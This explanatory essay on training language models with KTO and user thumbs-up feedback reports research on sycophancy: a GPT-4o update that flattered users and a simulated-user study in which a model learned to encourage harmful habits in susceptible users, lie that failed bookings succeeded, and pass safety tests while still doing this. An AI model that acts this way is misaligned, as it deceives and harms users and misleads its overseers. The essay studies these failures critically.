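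Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having acted on a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed it was false. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. A rating can therefore depend on whether the user gives it before or after learning how the advice turned out.

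The people who rate conversations differ from users in general, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same user would have rated a different reply. An experiment can make that comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied whether an AI's replies about a conflict with another person were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or sided with the user. People rated the quality of sycophantic replies 0.63 points higher, and their stated likelihood of returning rose by 0.82 points, but their willingness to repair the conflict fell by 1.34 points.

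More carefully collected feedback may do less harm than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite the harmful patterns. Its choices did not substantially increase or reduce the harmful replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

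On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

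OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made things worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including any thumbs-up data was risky.

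User approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

This account describes OpenAI using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and several reward signals score them. It mentions neither KTO nor prospect theory. The case is evidence about the ratings, whatever loss a developer applies to them. KTO would have done little to prevent the flattery, because it raises the probability of a flattering reply when a user gives that reply a thumbs-up.

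### Training with KTO on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested KTO on this kind of feedback, with simulated users. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, other language models simulated users in conversations with the model and scored its replies. Williams and colleagues labeled the highest-scoring conversations desirable and the lowest-scoring ones undesirable. They then ran KTO on these examples, with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, and repeated the process with the updated model.

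They tried four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

- Users with a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, told a chatbot therapist about it. The model learned to encourage the habit in users who would reward it for doing so.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
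- Users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then gave only some users profiles suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users had such profiles, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

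The way examples were selected may help explain how so few users could have this effect. The usual setting kept one conversation in sixteen as a desirable example, so 1,600 conversations would yield 100. Of those 1,600 conversations, 32 would be with susceptible users. If the desirable examples were selected from a single pool of all the conversations, susceptible users could supply up to 32% of them.

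KTO's tolerance of randomly flipped labels doesn't help here, because susceptible users reward the harmful reply consistently. Labels that are rare mistakes across the whole population can be the majority among these users. The user's profile was part of the prompt, so the model could learn to reply one way to susceptible users and another way to everyone else.

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in data from two public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

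The second remedy used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as undesirable examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

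No real person took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. They also don't attribute the results to KTO specifically. A simpler method that only imitated the highest-scoring conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, and harmful behaviour also rose in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained with KTO can learn to find and exploit weaknesses in its feedback, but it doesn't show how many real users have such weaknesses.

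### Inferring what people want, or maximising how they feel

A more accurate value function would probably not have prevented any of this. If a user enjoys flattery, a perfectly accurate model of that user's reaction gives flattery a high value, and training on that model produces more flattery.

A developer can use a model of human bias in two quite different ways. One is inference: treat people's judgments as distorted evidence of what they want, and use the model to correct the distortion. The other is to make the biased judgment itself the goal. Human-aware losses do the second, since reducing the loss increases the average of the value function. (DPO fits both descriptions. Its derivation infers a reward from people's choices, and its later reading as a human-aware loss treats the same formula as felt value.)

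The two uses can lead developers to choose different models. Suppose readers judge text by the 1992 function with its median parameters. Model A gives answers 3 units above the reference point on 60% of prompts and 3 units below it on the rest. Model B always gives a bland answer 0.2 units above it. A developer who uses the function for inference converts the felt values back into units of quality and prefers A, which averages 0.6 against B's 0.2. One who maximises felt value prefers B, which averages 0.24 against A's −0.79.

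Which developer is right depends on whether the readers' loss aversion is a mistake. If a bad answer upsets them more than a good one pleases them, that is a reason to avoid bad answers, even if we call it a bias. If they only expect bad answers to upset them more, as Kermer and colleagues found with gambles, the developer would be giving up quality to spare them a disappointment they wouldn't feel. Prospect theory can't be used to decide between these cases, because it describes what people choose, not what is good for them.

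Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how to infer people's reward functions from biased behaviour. They simulated the people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so an inference can't be checked against it. In one experiment, a simulated person moved around a small world of 10 states, choosing between two actions at each step. A program used this behaviour to estimate which of 64 possible reward functions the person had. Its penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. If all 64 are equally likely at the start, a program that ignores the behaviour has a penalty of 4.16. A program that uses the behaviour but gives the true reward function a probability of only 1% has a penalty of 4.61, so a bad inference from behaviour can be worse than ignoring the behaviour.

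With the wrong model of the person, the program sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing. It modeled people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and otherwise err at random, when they had a systematic bias. A program given the right type of bias but a somewhat wrong strength still did better than the one that modeled errors as random. For a choice between two options, noisy rationality is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the warning applies to ordinary preference training as well as to KTO. It is unknown how much harm this would do with judgments of text, since the experiments used toy worlds and the program learned from a series of actions.

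With the *correct* model of a person's bias, many biases made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, so their behaviour can't be used to infer that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

The bias modelled on prospect theory replaced a reward $r$ with $\log(1+|r|)$ for gains and $-c\log(1+|r|)$ for losses. It was the only type of bias that never made behaviour more informative about a person's rewards than rational behaviour. A plausible reason is that a person with this bias acts exactly like a rational person with different rewards, so the bias adds no new kind of evidence. A developer would still need to model it to recover the original rewards, but shouldn't expect it to make people's wishes easier to infer.

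A reference point that matches readers' actual expectations also creates a problem if it becomes part of the goal. Readers who expect little are easier to please, so a developer could raise felt value by keeping expectations low. KTO doesn't directly optimize for low expectations, because no gradient flows through its reference point. But a company that chose between whole products by their average felt value would still have an incentive to keep expectations low. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory reduces this incentive by also counting ordinary satisfaction with the outcome, which human-aware losses leave out.

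The value function is responsible for only some of these dangers. It must never decrease, so with a fixed reference point it can't rank a worse answer above a better one. It affects how training trades a large gain on one prompt against a small loss on another, or one user's reaction against another's. The flattery in GPT-4o and the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment came from an earlier step, when someone treated approval as a sign of a good answer. KTO can't correct this because it takes each label as given, and the value function only determines how strongly the label affects training.

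### Every loss assumes some utility function

Someone who objects to copying human bias still has to train with some loss function, and every loss function implies something about how outcomes are valued. Even a linear value function implies that a gain and a loss of equal size cancel out exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a loss function deliberately instead of relying on a default.

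This is the best reply to the objection, and no choice is indeed neutral. But the reply only supports making a deliberate choice, and gives no particular reason to copy people's biases. A developer of a medical chatbot might weight bad answers by the injuries they can cause, regardless of how loss-averse patients are about text. A developer of a brainstorming tool might accept many poor ideas to get one excellent one, even if the poor ones annoy users more than they should.

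Choosing a loss deliberately would also mean separating two questions that a human-aware loss combines: how the labels relate to what people want, and how to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. Prospect theory might help answer the first, but the second is a product decision, and the people it affects have a claim to be consulted. In practice, the weighting is often left at KTO's default settings.

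### One curve for many people

The default curve is also the same for everybody. Ethayarajh and colleagues ask how to find the best human-aware loss for each individual and setting. In their impact statement, they note that when users disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the answer that the majority prefers. This conflicts with many theories of fairness, they add, including those that follow the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off.

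Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can also favour a majority's mild preference over a minority's much stronger one, even without loss aversion. Suppose 60% of users find a sarcastic tone slightly better than a plain one, a gain of 1 unit each, while the other 40% find it much worse, a loss of 3 units each. The average effect of sarcasm is −0.6, but the labels would push the model towards it because they record only the direction of each opinion.

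Most labels may also come from a minority of users. If the 40% who dislike sarcasm rate answers three times as often as the others, they supply two thirds of the labels, and the model learns to answer plainly. At rating rates of 0.1% to 0.6%, small differences in who chooses to rate can decide which style the model learns.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that people's preferences and utility functions could become more alike over time, because preferences depend partly on the models people use. If a widely used model favours the majority's taste, users may grow accustomed to it, and their later ratings would then agree more than their original tastes did. They don't measure this effect, and it would be hard to detect in the ratings because increasing agreement would look like users becoming more satisfied.

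They also see an advantage in KTO's use of single verdicts, which are cheap to collect. Developers could gather more of them from groups underrepresented in existing datasets, and serve different models to different users.

Current work on personalisation mostly changes the data and leaves the curve alone. The method of Ma and colleagues trains a small add-on to the model for each user, with other people's texts as the bad examples. It corrects for what everyone has in common by estimating an overlap $\alpha$ between the user and the others, and computes the penalty from the bad examples as

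$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{own}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{others}}$ is the average loss from treating other people's texts as bad, and $L_{\text{own}}$ is what the loss would be if the user's own texts were treated the same way. If the overlap is 0.5, $L_{\text{others}}$ is 0.9 and $L_{\text{own}}$ is 1.2, the penalty is 0.6 instead of 0.9. The reference point is personal too, since it comes from running averages of the rewards on the two sets of texts. But every user has the same logarithmic curve, so loss aversion and sensitivity to large gains are not fitted to the individual.

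Fitting a personal curve would take much more information than products now collect. At the rate in Nam and colleagues' logs, a typical developer would need about four months to produce a single rating, and one rating isn't enough to estimate a reference point, a curvature and a loss-aversion coefficient. Laboratory judgments that record how much better one answer is than another would be more useful, but few users would complete hundreds of them.

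Personalisation also worsens the problem that Williams and colleagues found. Their model harmed susceptible users because it could tell them apart from other users, and they expect per-user add-ons to make this worse. A personal value function fitted to a user who loves flattery would describe that user more accurately than KTO's default does, but it would be a worse training target.
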